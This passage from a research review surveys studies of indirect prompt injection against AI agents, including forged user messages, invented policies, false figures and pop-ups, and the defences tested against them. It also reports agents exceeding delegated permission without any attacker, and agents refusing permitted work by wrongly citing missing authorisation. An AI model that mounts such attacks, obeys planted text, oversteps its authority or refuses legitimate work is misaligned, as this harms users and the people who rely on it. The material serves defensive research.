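| Part of the decision | Planted text in the refund dispute | No defence | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | A request for the larger refund | 15.0 | 2.4 |
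| Decision rule | An invented policy that adds repair costs | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Consequences | A warning that the smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7 | 2.7 |
| Available actions | A claim that the system can't process the smaller sum | 19.0 | 3.9 |
| Observations | A claim that the recorded sum leaves out an allowance | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| Current state | A false statement of the authorised total | 18.6 | 12.1 |

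Each model went through 1,433 attacked runs, and in 90 of them the text combined several of these approaches. Without a defence, the overall success rate was 17.0%, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1.

All six approaches fit the task, including the plain request for a larger refund, so the benchmark compares different ways of fitting the task. Without a defence, the differences between them are mostly too small to rely on. Only false rules clearly succeeded more often than plain requests, by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 10.4). In the office cases, the order reversed for false statements about the current state, which succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 19.2% for plain requests.

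The type of harm may help explain that reversal. When the harm was a wrong value in a tool call, such as an amount or a recipient, false statements about the state succeeded in 23.3% of runs and plain requests in 9.4%. When the harm was in text that the agent wrote, such as the body of an email, plain requests succeeded in 22.9% of runs and false statements in 12.7%. Most of the office cases were of this second type.

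The pattern is much clearer under the removal defence, which is part of a system called DRIFT. A language model examines what each tool returns and deletes instructions that conflict with the user's request before the agent reads them. In the runs with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the defence completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the objective, but only 26% to 34% of those on observations and the current state. The attacks it missed worked about as well as they would have without any defence, so the success rate fell to 2.4% for the objective but stayed at 9.5% for observations and 12.1% for the current state. Allowing for the margin of error, the gap from the objective is 3.4 to 11.2 points for observations and 5.9 to 14.0 points for the current state.

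The defence looks for text that resembles an instruction, such as a request for a larger refund. Deleting everything that resembles a false total would also remove the records the agent needs. The agents had a similar weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the text as suspicious or manipulative in 69.2% of the cases where it openly rejected an attack on its objective. Both models whose responses the researchers examined made such remarks least often when the text misstated an observation or the current state.

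Progent, which tests each tool call against a policy generated for the task, left the attack success rate at 15.4%. The attacker needed only a wrong amount or recipient in a call that the task required anyway, so the call rarely violated the policy. CaMeL, which accepts important values only from trusted fields, cut the rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 95.3%. Repeating the user's request after every tool result cut the rate to 10.4% without reducing the completion of ordinary tasks, and ARGUS cut it to 9.8%. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the published systems to their own test environment, so the original versions might do better or worse.

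### Knowing what the user asked

The attackers in this benchmark could predict roughly what an agent would be doing, as a vendor can predict that someone will process its invoice. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) measured how much it helps an attacker to know the task more exactly. They drew pop-ups on the screens of agents that operate a computer or browser. Each pop-up had a headline summarising the user's request, an instruction to click and an "OK" label. On average, agents running on models from 2024 clicked at 86% of the steps where a pop-up appeared.

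The researchers then changed only the headline. Across three set-ups with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, both from 2024, the average click rate was 82% when the headline summarised the real request. It fell to 32% when the headline came from a language model's guess at the request, based on what was on the screen. The same models clicked pop-ups with no text in fewer than 4% of steps, so the box alone was not the cause.

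A real attacker would rarely know the user's exact words, so 32% is the more realistic figure for those models. Cues unrelated to the task sometimes worked too. A fake virus warning got a click rate of 90% from an agent that used GPT-4-Turbo, a 2024 model, and saw only screenshots. The same warning got 1.1% when an agent using GPT-4o, also from 2024, received text labels for the items on the screen. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that safety training on text helped in that set-up.

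Telling the 2024 models in the system prompt to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. A more specific warning, which also covered instructions to click, lowered the click rate by about a quarter, but it might also make an agent ignore useful instructions on the screen. Repeating a warning at every step brought the click rate down to 5.9% for the screenshot agent running on the 2024 model GPT-4-Turbo, though the agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks. It completed only 8% of its tasks, compared with 18% when there were no pop-ups.

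### Relevance or better writing?

People who tailor an attack to a task probably also write it with more care, which alone could make it more successful. Comparing it with a weak attack makes the effect of relevance even harder to isolate. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) compares several general-purpose phrasings, and a message presented as important did better than a command to ignore previous instructions, though neither depended on the details of the task. Researchers who compare a tailored attack with an "ignore" command will therefore attribute to relevance some of the difference that comes from the command's poor phrasing.

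The "ignore" command can even make an attack less effective. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) describes a test on a system that assigns probabilities to possible decisions. The researchers kept the attacker's goal the same and added an order to disregard earlier instructions, which on average lowered the probability of the decision the attacker wanted. The probability hardly changed in most cases but fell sharply in a minority. One likely reason is that developers have trained models on this familiar phrase, but the test doesn't establish that.

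Wording can also greatly affect whether an attack succeeds, even when its goal stays the same. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the attacker wants an agent to store a false memory for later use. With GPT-5.4, an explicit request to save the information succeeded in 97.5% of trials and an indirect phrasing in 8.3%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 24.2% and 0%. An open request can therefore work better than subtle text. However, the explicit request also matches a tool that the agent has, so this experiment doesn't entirely separate the effect of wording from that of fit.

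Many benchmarks mix planted instructions that fit the user's task with ones that don't. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) acknowledges this about its own scenarios. In one, the user wants to send a thank-you message and the planted text asks for a hidden copy to be sent to a stranger, which is unrelated to thanking anyone. In others, the planted request is closer to the user's task. Because the researchers didn't control for how closely the two were related, some of the differences they measured between types of attack may come from the choice of tasks.

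Better writing still doesn't easily explain all of the results. Gong and colleagues used a single bare instruction in every attack, with no persuasive framing, and the near targets still succeeded more often, although the goals differed. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon reworded their attacks to make them harder to detect. A separate detector then caught 31.9% of the false statements about the current state, down from 66.3%. But with the removal defence, these attacks succeeded slightly less often than before, 9.8% compared with 12.2%. Attacks on the objective also became harder to detect, but their success rate stayed near 2%.

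The most direct evidence that relevance itself has an effect comes from the pop-up headlines and from Korgul and colleagues' light tailoring of web text, because in both cases little changed except the reference to the user's task. The size of the effect on current models is uncertain, since the pop-up experiment used models from 2024 and the tailoring experiment covered only two tasks. A cleaner test would place identical text in several tasks, only some of which it suits, to keep the quality of the writing constant.

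## False claims of permission

Even when an action clearly fits the task, an agent has to judge whether anyone has permitted it. Planted text can include a false claim of permission, such as Olivia Sanchez's remark that the email assistant is already authorised to send acknowledgments. An assistant that believes her will conclude that sending one is part of its job.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian study such claims using contextual integrity, the privacy theory that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. An email like this one conflates who is asking with the condition for granting the request, and the theory separates the two.

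### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and used it to argue that public surveillance violates a right to privacy. Her later *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy. Tenants lose no privacy when they give a building's owner details of their finances, because owners normally receive such details. A priest who repeats a confession to a third party does violate privacy, even though the information has spread no further than the tenants' did.

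What separates these cases is a norm, which Nissenbaum distinguishes from a rule. Rules tend to be explicit and to come from an authority, while norms may be unwritten, change over time or be familiar only to the people in one place. Norms about information have five parameters:

- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about;
- the type of information;
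- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information may pass.

The last is the least familiar, though consent is a common example. Others include confidentiality, a legal duty to disclose, a sale, and a judge's warrant. Consent can come from someone other than the subject. Nissenbaum cites a US health-privacy rule that lets a healthcare organisation show patients their own psychotherapy notes only if their psychiatrist has approved it.

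She insists on specifying all five parameters, because a description that omits one is ambiguous. With a street camera, for example, the transmission principle is no longer reciprocal, because people on the street can see the passers-by who see them but can't see who is watching through the camera. Defenders of the camera may point out that any passer-by could see the same people, but comparing only the type of information would miss this change.

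Established norms can still be wrong. Nissenbaum favours them by default, then asks whose interests a practice serves, how it fits with ethical and political values, and whether it supports the purposes of its setting. Medical confidentiality protects patients from embarrassment and makes them more willing to see a doctor. The same medical purposes may justify telling health officials about a contagious disease against the patient's wishes.

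### From disclosures to actions

Much of the earlier work on language models applied the theory to disclosures of private data. *EIA* (2024), an early study of environmental injection against web agents, examined whether planted content could make an agent leak private data it had received for a legitimate task. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the theory to an agent's actions in general, such as sending an email, updating a record or approving an expense. The table shows the acknowledgment to Sanchez alongside Nissenbaum's healthcare example.

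| Parameter | Psychotherapy notes | Acknowledgment to Sanchez |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The healthcare organisation | The user, through the assistant |
| Recipient | The patient | Sanchez |
| Subject | The patient | The company and its supplier agreement |
| Information type | Psychotherapy notes | Confirmation about a contract |
| Transmission principle | The psychiatrist's prior approval | The user's authorisation, or a policy the assistant can verify |

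The first four rows look normal. Colleagues often acknowledge contracts by email, and those four entries stay the same in the companion test, where the user does ask for confirmations. Only the transmission principle differs. Here the user asked for a summary, which does not authorise any outgoing email, and Sanchez's sentence supplies a condition that the user never set.

It also matters who gives the permission. The user can delegate acknowledgments by telling the assistant to handle them. If Sanchez reports that the user said this, the assistant has only a colleague's claim about delegation and should treat it as one, even if the wording is identical.

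The theory doesn't fit an agent's actions perfectly. An acknowledgment does more to commit a company to something than to reveal facts about anyone, so "subject" has to be read loosely. Deleting a file may pass no information to anybody. Nissenbaum herself was moving toward a sixth parameter, for how a recipient uses information, and an agent's actions arguably strengthen the case for adding one. Still, the five parameters are enough to locate the error in the experiments that follow. The error nearly always concerns the transmission principle or the source of the permission.

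To act appropriately, an agent has to identify the parameters correctly and judge what the relevant norm allows. It may have to infer that norm from a casual remark, and when one message contains several requests, it has to judge each separately. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian test all four abilities, but they include an attacker only in the tests of the first two.

### When the user seems to have said it

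The main attack used 150 scenarios in which the user asked for something like a summary and authorised no outgoing mail. The email assistant and the attacker both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker was a separate agent that could see the assistant's system prompt. The attack was adaptive, meaning that the attacker wrote emails and revised them based on the assistant's responses. The attacker had three independent series of up to 15 attempts at each scenario, and any call to the email-sending tool counted as a success.

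It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, or 145 of the 150. Fixed emails with claims like Sanchez's had succeeded in 0.67%.

Comparing these two figures overstates the effect of the attacker's skill, because one reflects up to 45 attempts and the other only one. The attacker's first email is a fairer comparison. It succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so repetition explains only part of the increase. But even that email drew on the researchers' knowledge, because the attacker's instructions specified which kind of false claim to favour.

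That claim was usually a forged earlier message from the user. The forgery makes the user appear to grant permission, whereas Sanchez writes as a colleague who says that permission exists. Choi and colleagues also exploited an agent's trust in an apparent author, by disguising part of an email's body as a second email. An attacker who forged an earlier message did not need to imitate the markers that separate data fields, because people routinely include earlier messages in their replies and a sender can invent one.

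The assistant's reasoning changed accordingly. In one scenario, a user called Michelle asks for a summary of messages from human resources about training. The fixed email says that a colleague in compliance has cleared her assistant to send routine acknowledgments. The assistant summarised the email, pointed out the claim and told her, "I have not received any such instruction or authorization from you directly". In its reasoning, it identified the email as a prompt injection. When the email instead contained a forged message from Michelle, the same model described the arrangement as something she had "explicitly stated", reminded her of it in the summary and sent the confirmation.

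So the assistant was still following a sensible norm, that the user may delegate routine replies, but it applied that norm to a false account of who had spoken. Even when it accepted the forgery, it did not always act on it. In one failed attempt it took the message to be Michelle's but left the reply to her, because the confirmation would go into a formal audit record. An agent has to judge both who gave a permission and what the permission covers, and it can get one right and the other wrong.

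Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then took the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave them unchanged to assistants running on other models.

| Model | Success rate of the transferred emails |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% |

Each rate was higher than the same model's rate with the fixed emails. Attacks that append an optimised string of tokens often fail on models other than their target. A forged approval probably transfers better between models because it is ordinary prose that any capable model can interpret. The transfer also makes it unlikely that the main result arose only because a model was attacking a copy of itself.

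### How much the attacker knew

The attacker in this experiment had the email assistant's system prompt, which an outsider writing to a company's employees normally wouldn't have. The prompt listed acceptable grounds for sending mail, which would help anyone trying to invent a convincing permission. The transfer test varied the model but not the assistant's instructions, so it provides little evidence of how well the emails would work against a prompt the attacker had never seen.

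The prompt also made the assistant readier to act than many real ones would be. The assistant had instructions to send an email immediately whenever it judged one appropriate, without drafting it or asking the user first. These instructions can't explain the increase by themselves, because the assistant also had them when it resisted the fixed emails. But they removed a safeguard, since an assistant that wrongly believed it had permission had no reason to mention that permission to the user before acting on it.

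The agent also couldn't look up the permission. It could send mail but couldn't search the user's sent messages, where a genuine message from Michelle would have been. A human assistant with access to her mailbox could have checked in under a minute. The experiment therefore measures how an agent judges a claim of permission without reliable evidence of who wrote it and when. Many products may have the same limitation, but 96.7% isn't an estimate of how often they would fail.

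The harm was modest as well. A language model generated the scenarios, which mostly involve confirming things such as meetings, training and expenses. Some of these confirmations commit the user to something, but the success rate does not show how often the attack would work for money transfers or deletions, which a model might be more reluctant to carry out.

### Appeals to urgency and interest

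In a variant of the attack, the emails were not supposed to contain false claims of permission. The attacker's instructions forbade it to invent quotations, policies or earlier agreements. It had to persuade the assistant that replying was right, for instance because silence would harm the user or because users expect a good assistant to act independently.

These arguments are difficult for an agent to handle because they resemble the considerations by which Nissenbaum judges norms. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks the agent to confirm a meeting and says an important client has been waiting since Monday and might leave. Confirming the meeting serves the user if this is true, but if someone made it up, the appeal to the user's interests is the attack. They argue more generally that an agent that can't tell two such cases apart will get at least one of them wrong.

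The arguments rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the reported rate comes from GPT-5.2, which sent an email in 79.0% of cases. The researchers rightly treat this test as qualitative, because the attacker didn't reliably obey its restrictions and some of the successful emails still claimed that the user had agreed to the action. The 79.0% therefore includes both persuasion and false permission, in unknown proportions. It also isn't comparable with the 96.7%, because the model and system prompt were different. The prompt now told the assistant to check with the user when it was unclear whether to send.

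In one run, the assistant confirmed a speaking engagement on the user's behalf after receiving an email that contained no invented permission. The sender had only stressed that the user was busy and that assistants normally handle such things. In another, the attacker ran out of arguments and claimed a standing arrangement with the user. The assistant replied that it had no record of one, and was more guarded than when the attacker had only pressed for a quick reply. Two runs prove little, but they suggest that a model can be alert to an unsupported claim of permission and still overlook that it has no permission.

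### Overreach without an attacker

In the other two experiments, nobody makes a false statement or tries to mislead the agent. A colleague asks, perhaps in good faith, for something the user never delegated. The agent can still exceed its permission, so these tests show how much of the problem exists without an attacker.

The history test has 300 scenarios in email, software, project management and finance. In each, the user lets the agent handle certain requests from a particular colleague. The colleague may first make one, three, five or ten requests of that kind, then makes one that goes beyond what the user allowed. In one finance scenario, an accounting director tells the agent to produce standard reports and summaries whenever a colleague called Olivia asks. After ten such requests, Olivia asks it to approve a travel expense, which the agent should refer to the director.

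The researchers ran every scenario with and without the intervening requests. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent carried out the request it should have referred to the user.

| Model | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

When the models saw examples of approved requests, overreach fell by about three quarters for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by a quarter to a third for the other two. The examples seem to have shown the models what the user had meant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's instructions to GPT-5 for generating the scenarios were based on the opposite assumption, that a run of approved requests would tempt an agent to extend its own authority.

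A longer conversation might lower the rates simply by making a model less likely to call tools. To check this, the researchers ended some conversations with a request that the user had delegated. The models carried out 91.6% to 95.0% of these requests without a conversation history and 93.0% to 94.0% with one, so the history had not made them less likely to do permitted work.

Not every case of overreach was clearly a mistake. In a project-management scenario, the user says that the agent may "make or update tasks" when a colleague called Lena asks. Lena later wants a task marked as high priority, and the test counts it as an error if the agent does so, though many people would call that updating a task. Of the 300 final requests, 82 are of this adjacent kind, which carries about the same risk as the delegated work and which the researchers' own instructions describe as the most ambiguous.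 Counting compliance as an error is easier to defend for the other 218, because they involve riskier actions such as forwarding confidential files or deleting emails. In the expense scenario, the director had even asked the agent to check before any approvals.

The improvement was also shown only with a history of legitimate requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that someone who can shape an agent's early interactions might use them to give it a false idea of what the user permits, but they didn't test this.

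### Two requests in one email

The mixed-request test has 100 scenarios from 50 professional fields. In one of them, a company's chief lawyer, Sam Okafor, has told an assistant that it may log status updates and schedule internal meetings for the paralegals. A paralegal forwards an email from an outside law firm with two requests. The first is to mark a patent matter as under review, which Okafor's permission covers. The second is to tell the outside lawyer that the company accepts the wording of a liability clause, which the permission doesn't cover.

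The models nearly always completed the permitted action. The table shows how often they also wrote to the outside contact, first when the user only described what the assistant may do, then when the user added that external communication needs personal approval.

| Model | Permission only | With an explicit boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

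Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that permission for one request carries over to the other because both arrive in the same thread. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, since it never presented the external request alone. A model might have granted it then too. The measure is also strict. Any email to an outside address counted as a violation, so even a polite note saying that Okafor would reply in person would have counted.

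The effect of the boundary is clearer, because the emails stayed the same and only the user's statement changed. A single sentence stopped two of the three models. In these scenarios, however, the sentence named the type of action that the colleague was about to request. Real users would have to anticipate the problem, and most delegate tasks without much thought. If they state the boundary too broadly, the assistant will also hold back emails that it should have sent.

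In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. For example, an agent asked which emails to delete might delete some itself. They tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in 6,864 runs, and the agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of them.

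The study compared runs with and without an attacker, using 87 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same user request and the same forbidden action. One version contained planted text, either a direct command or a forged policy or approval. The other contained an ordinary pressure, such as an urgent item just outside the task or a permitted route that took more steps. The agents exceeded their permission in 17.6% of runs with planted text and in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure.

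These results don't show that attackers are the lesser danger, because the planted texts were fixed, like the emails that hardly ever fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 before an adaptive attacker took over. But a test that includes only attacks will miss many of the failures. A model may also pass such a test because it has learned to recognise suspicious text, without understanding its permissions.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The researchers don't claim that asking caused the difference, since agents may have asked in runs where they were already being more careful. The simulated user was also ideal, in that it always answered, was sure of what it wanted and never agreed to anything outside the original permission.

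### Permission that the agent can check

If forged messages work because an agent can't tell who wrote them, reliable information about the author should help. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. The scenarios in each pair have the same request and document, and differ only in a fact about authority. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo's author is a verified member of staff in one scenario and an unverified outsider in the other, so the agent should send the list only in the first.

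When the models couldn't see that fact, they had no way to tell the two halves of a pair apart. Ten models performed both actions in 55% of pairs and neither in 34%. They got both halves right in 5.8%, purely through random variation in their output. This lack of information is realistic for at least one family of products. The researchers read the code of four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat services, including OpenClaw, and found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do.

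They then had the software label each document with its author and state whether it had verified that author. In the pairs where the right answer depended on the document's author, the share with both halves right rose from 6.2% to 49.6%. In another group of pairs, a verified colleague made the request in both halves, but the permissions in force covered it in only one. The author label made no significant difference there, while a list of permissions raised the share from 6.2% to 50.2%. This agrees with Nissenbaum's insistence on all five parameters, because knowing who is asking doesn't establish what that person may ask for.

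Attackers can also forge author labels and permissions. When a document contained one of these forgeries, the ten models tested followed it in 25 of 300 runs. Six models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions. The models had been told to trust only the labels supplied by the software. The forgeries were fixed, so an attacker who adapts them might succeed more often.

Most of the remaining errors were refusals. Even with both kinds of information, the models failed to complete 37% of the requests they should have carried out. In 22% of a sample of 500 such failures, the model cited the sensitivity of the material, for example that it was personnel data, although the person asking was entitled to use it. In another 12%, the model claimed that an authorisation was missing when it was there. Some failures had other causes, such as the limit of five turns per run. The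 scoring also assumes that a verified colleague may give work to someone else's agent, which not every office would accept.

Good labels can also disappear during a long task, because agents that run for hours condense earlier parts of the conversation into a summary to save space. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines how this affects safeguards such as Progent and DRIFT, which work out the permitted actions from the user's request. Suppose a user asks how much they spent in March, and one of the transactions contains text telling the agent to pay a stranger. Progent blocks the payment, because a question about spending doesn't authorize any payments. After the conversation has been condensed, however, the safeguard may read the summary instead of the request, and the summary can include the attacker's text. The safeguard then treats a report of what the user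 said as the user's own words, the same mistake Claude Sonnet 4.6 made with Michelle's forged message.

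## Where the cue appears

The same words can divert an agent in one place and have no effect in another. In one test, a coding agent read the same planted instruction in two files. It followed the instruction in the README, which explains a software project to newcomers, and ignored the one in a data file. Without reliable evidence of who wrote a text, an agent may decide whether to follow it based partly on the kind of document it appears in.

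Guo, Liu and colleagues (October 2026), a different team from the one behind *IH-Challenge*, report this test in *Where You Inject Matters*. They call the pattern the trust region effect because agents behave as though they trust some regions of their environment more than others.

### The trust region effect

A surface is a particular place in the environment where planted content can appear, such as a README file or a calendar entry. Guo and colleagues write an injection as

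I = (c, ℓ), with ℓ = (s, p),

where c is the content and ℓ its location. The location consists of a surface s and a position p at the start, middle or end of that surface. For each attacker's goal, they kept c the same and changed only ℓ. They counted successes only among the runs in which the agent had read the text:

ASR(ℓ) = Pr(the attack succeeds | the agent read the injection, ℓ).

The researchers checked that the agent had retrieved the planted text by searching for the exact wording in what it retrieved. Without this check, a file that the agent never opened would look safe.

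The comparison needs long tasks, because an agent that answers after one search passes few surfaces. The researchers built 30 such tasks in three testbeds, with 36 surfaces and 24 attackers' goals:

- Coding tasks combined up to five smaller jobs in one project and had 19 surfaces.
- Tool-use tasks each strung together six to eight AgentDojo tasks. They had 13 surfaces, including hotel reviews, bank transfers and calendar entries.
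- Office workflows had four surfaces: a comment on GitHub, a message on Slack, a page of a team wiki and an issue ticket.

An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the planted instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's README and TODO files as when it was in the code and data files. The table gives the success rates (in per cent) for four of the seven goals in the coding testbed. The success rates for the other three goals, which included deleting a system file, never exceeded 2% on any surface.

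| Surface | List all files | Add insecure database code | Copy the account file | Write a biased selection function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86 | 79 | 17 | 0 |
| TODO | 61 | 59 | 0 | 4 |
| Code files | 19 | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Data files | 30 | 28 | 5 | 5 |

The average of 2.6 comes almost entirely from the first two goals. For the biased function the order reverses, and the agent never deleted the file, wherever the cue appeared. Location therefore seems to matter most for requests the agent might have accepted anyway, such as listing files, which coding agents do all the time.

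An agent has good reasons to give a README more weight than a table of numbers. OpenAI's Model Spec treats a README as text that the user normally expects a coding agent to heed, and a TODO file lists work to be done. In this experiment, the user also began every coding task by asking the agent to look over the project, including any documentation. That request arguably gives the documentation some of the user's authority, and the researchers didn't test the tasks without it.

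Telling an agent where to look can also make attacks in other places less successful. On the networking site that Korgul and colleagues copied, telling the agent to look in the "About" section made attacks there slightly more successful, but the success rate in the recommendations section fell from 29% to 20%.

The ranking of surfaces also differs between agents. In the tool-use testbed, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was most susceptible to text in web pages, reviews and local files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to shared documents and calendar entries. In the coding testbed, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. It often followed instructions in the documentation when it read them, but it would usually have missed an attack that relied on those files.

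GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the planted text in at most 2.6% of cases in any testbed, too rarely to show much of a pattern. All these results come from fixed wording, so they don't show whether a stronger attack would bring the pattern back. Risky surfaces are also hard to predict. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to pick the most effective locations, it did no better overall than a fixed ranking based on earlier results. The same text influenced the agent less on every surface in the coding project than it did in the user's prompt or a tool's description.

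The position within a surface had a smaller effect. Injected text succeeded most often at the end in all three testbeds, but in the coding tasks the difference between the end and the start was negligible (13.0% against 12.6%). The difference was larger in the office workflows, at 5.7% against 2.3%, and in the tool-use tasks with the 2024 model GPT-4o, at 51.2% against 39.5%. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when an attacker could write to several fields of a tool's result, attacks in the last field succeeded most often.

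Guo and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to what they have read most recently, just before they choose their next action.

"Trust" here refers only to these differences in behaviour. The researchers didn't look inside the models, so they can't tell whether GPT-5.4 represents a README as closer to the user's own words or just treats its contents as more relevant. Ye and colleagues' method for measuring role confusion could help answer this for open models.

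### Ignoring and refusing

Most of the planted instructions failed, but for different reasons. In the tool-use testbed, GPT-5.4 followed only 0.3% of those it read. Of the failures, it refused 33.2%, by flagging or rejecting the instruction, and ignored the other 66.8%, neither acting on the instruction nor rejecting it. GPT-4o, from 2024, ignored 81.3% of the instructions that failed and refused only 0.7%. In the remaining 18.0%, it tried to do what the attacker wanted but didn't manage it. A success rate counts those runs as safe, although a more capable agent that tried the same thing would have done the damage.

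Ignoring an injected instruction and refusing it both protect the user in that run, but a refusal provides more information. It shows that the model recognised the instruction as one it shouldn't follow, and it can alert the user that someone has tampered with a file or page. If the model ignores the instruction without saying so, the user gets no warning, and it is unclear why the attack failed. The model may have treated the text as having no authority, or the text may have had too little to do with the task. In the second case, the protection lasts only until the attacker writes something more relevant.

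*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Mohammadreza Rashidi, May 2026) calls these two possibilities principled rejection and incidental bypass. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the second can fail. In one experiment, the researchers planted instructions in emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 16.7% of cases when the user wanted the harmless emails summarised, and in 96.7% when the user wanted replies to them. Replying already involved writing and sending messages, so the attacker's request looked like part of the user's task. A test that used only summaries would have made the model look fairly safe.

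A model's silence about a planted request isn't always luck, however. A model that follows OpenAI's advice to ignore clearly unrelated instructions has no need to comment on them. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 finished an audit of access permissions and never mentioned a planted request to change them, which Rashidi interprets in this way. Guo and colleagues would have counted the same run as "ignored". The model's answer fits both interpretations, and one way to test them is to move the request to a place or task where it looks more relevant.

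Whether a model recognises an attack can depend on where the attack appears. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, explicitly identified the attack in 66.5% of cases when it came as a pop-up on a news page, but in fewer than 16% when it came by email.

### How far into the task

An agent reads its surroundings one piece at a time, so a planted instruction also has a position in the sequence, which Rashidi calls its injection depth. An instruction at depth 1 appears in the result of the first tool call, one at depth 2 in the result of the second, and so on. Depth had a stronger effect than any other attack feature the study varied, although the choice of model made an even bigger difference.

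The study used 20 scenarios, each with a planned sequence of three tools. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, in 20 attempts at each depth.

| Depth | Agent reached the text | Agent followed it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the text at any depth, but this was only partly due to resistance. In 9 of its 20 attempts at depth 1, it called no tools and so never encountered the text.

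Rashidi splits the success rate at depth d into two factors:

ASR(d) = P(reached | d) × P(followed | reached, d).

The product is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 at depth 1 and 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 at depth 2. Most of the drop comes from the first factor. In one scenario, the user asks which meetings are on the calendar this week. The 2024 model checked only the calendar before answering, so it never saw the text planted in the contact list.

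Guo and colleagues found that reading order had little effect. They had GPT-5.4 work through the four surfaces of one office task in all 24 possible orders, in 1,440 runs. The planted text succeeded in 6.8% of cases when its surface came first, 3.5% when it came second, 5.4% when it came third and 4.9% when it came last. The confidence intervals overlap, and the rates do not decline steadily.

Differences in design could explain why the two studies disagree. The most important is that Guo and colleagues left out runs in which the agent hadn't read the text, which removes the factor behind most of the decline Rashidi found. Guo's task also sent the agent to all four surfaces, while many of Rashidi's scenarios needed only one tool call and none needed more than three. Rashidi's zero at depth 4 or 5 is therefore weak evidence about tasks that need that many calls.

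Rashidi's design also changes the surface along with the depth. In the calendar scenario, depth 1 text is in the calendar and depth 2 text is in the contact list, so an effect of the surface could look like an effect of depth. Guo and colleagues avoided this by putting each surface in each position equally often. The models in the two studies are also about two years apart.

Even counting only the attempts in which the 2024 model reached the text, it followed the text in 67% of them at depth 1 and 29% at depth 3. Rashidi suggests that harmless results give the model a sense of the task, which makes a late instruction look out of place. But the 29% is two cases out of seven, so the decline could easily be due to chance.

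Guo and colleagues' test could have missed a moderate effect of order because it used a single task and success rates were around 5%. Even the gap between surfaces is hard to establish at such low rates. Slack had the highest rate (6.9%) and the issue tracker the lowest (1.4%), but their confidence intervals overlap slightly.

Another of their results fits Rashidi's suggestion better. In coding tasks with a single job, GPT-5.4 followed 23.8% of the planted instructions it read, compared with 12.2% in tasks with two or three jobs and 10.7% in tasks with four or five. Longer tasks might dilute the attacker's text, but they also contain different jobs and files, so length may not be the cause.

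Mou and colleagues tested long tasks, averaging almost 16 steps, and their results support the view that early text is more dangerous. Attacks at the earliest point where the agent would meet planted text succeeded more often than attacks at later points. However, each point was a different surface, so this comparison also mixes the effects of place and time. The runs used to calculate their success rate also include those in which the agent never reached the text.

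Cao and colleagues showed the agent the malicious message either immediately, for instance as the first email in the inbox, or later. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was more susceptible when the message appeared early, while Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 2024, was more susceptible when it appeared late.

The studies give good evidence that an agent is more likely to read early text, but only weak evidence that it is more likely to obey that text once read. This matters for Rashidi's advice to check at least the first tool result. That check would have covered 12 of the 18 successful attacks on the 2024 model, but an agent that routinely reads a dozen files would face most of its risk afterward.

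### Screens and web pages

An agent can read a web page as text, from either the page's code or the simplified outline that browsers provide for screen readers, or it can look at a screenshot. The choice of format may not matter much for text that is visible on the page. Korgul and colleagues tried all three formats and found very small differences in how often attacks succeeded.

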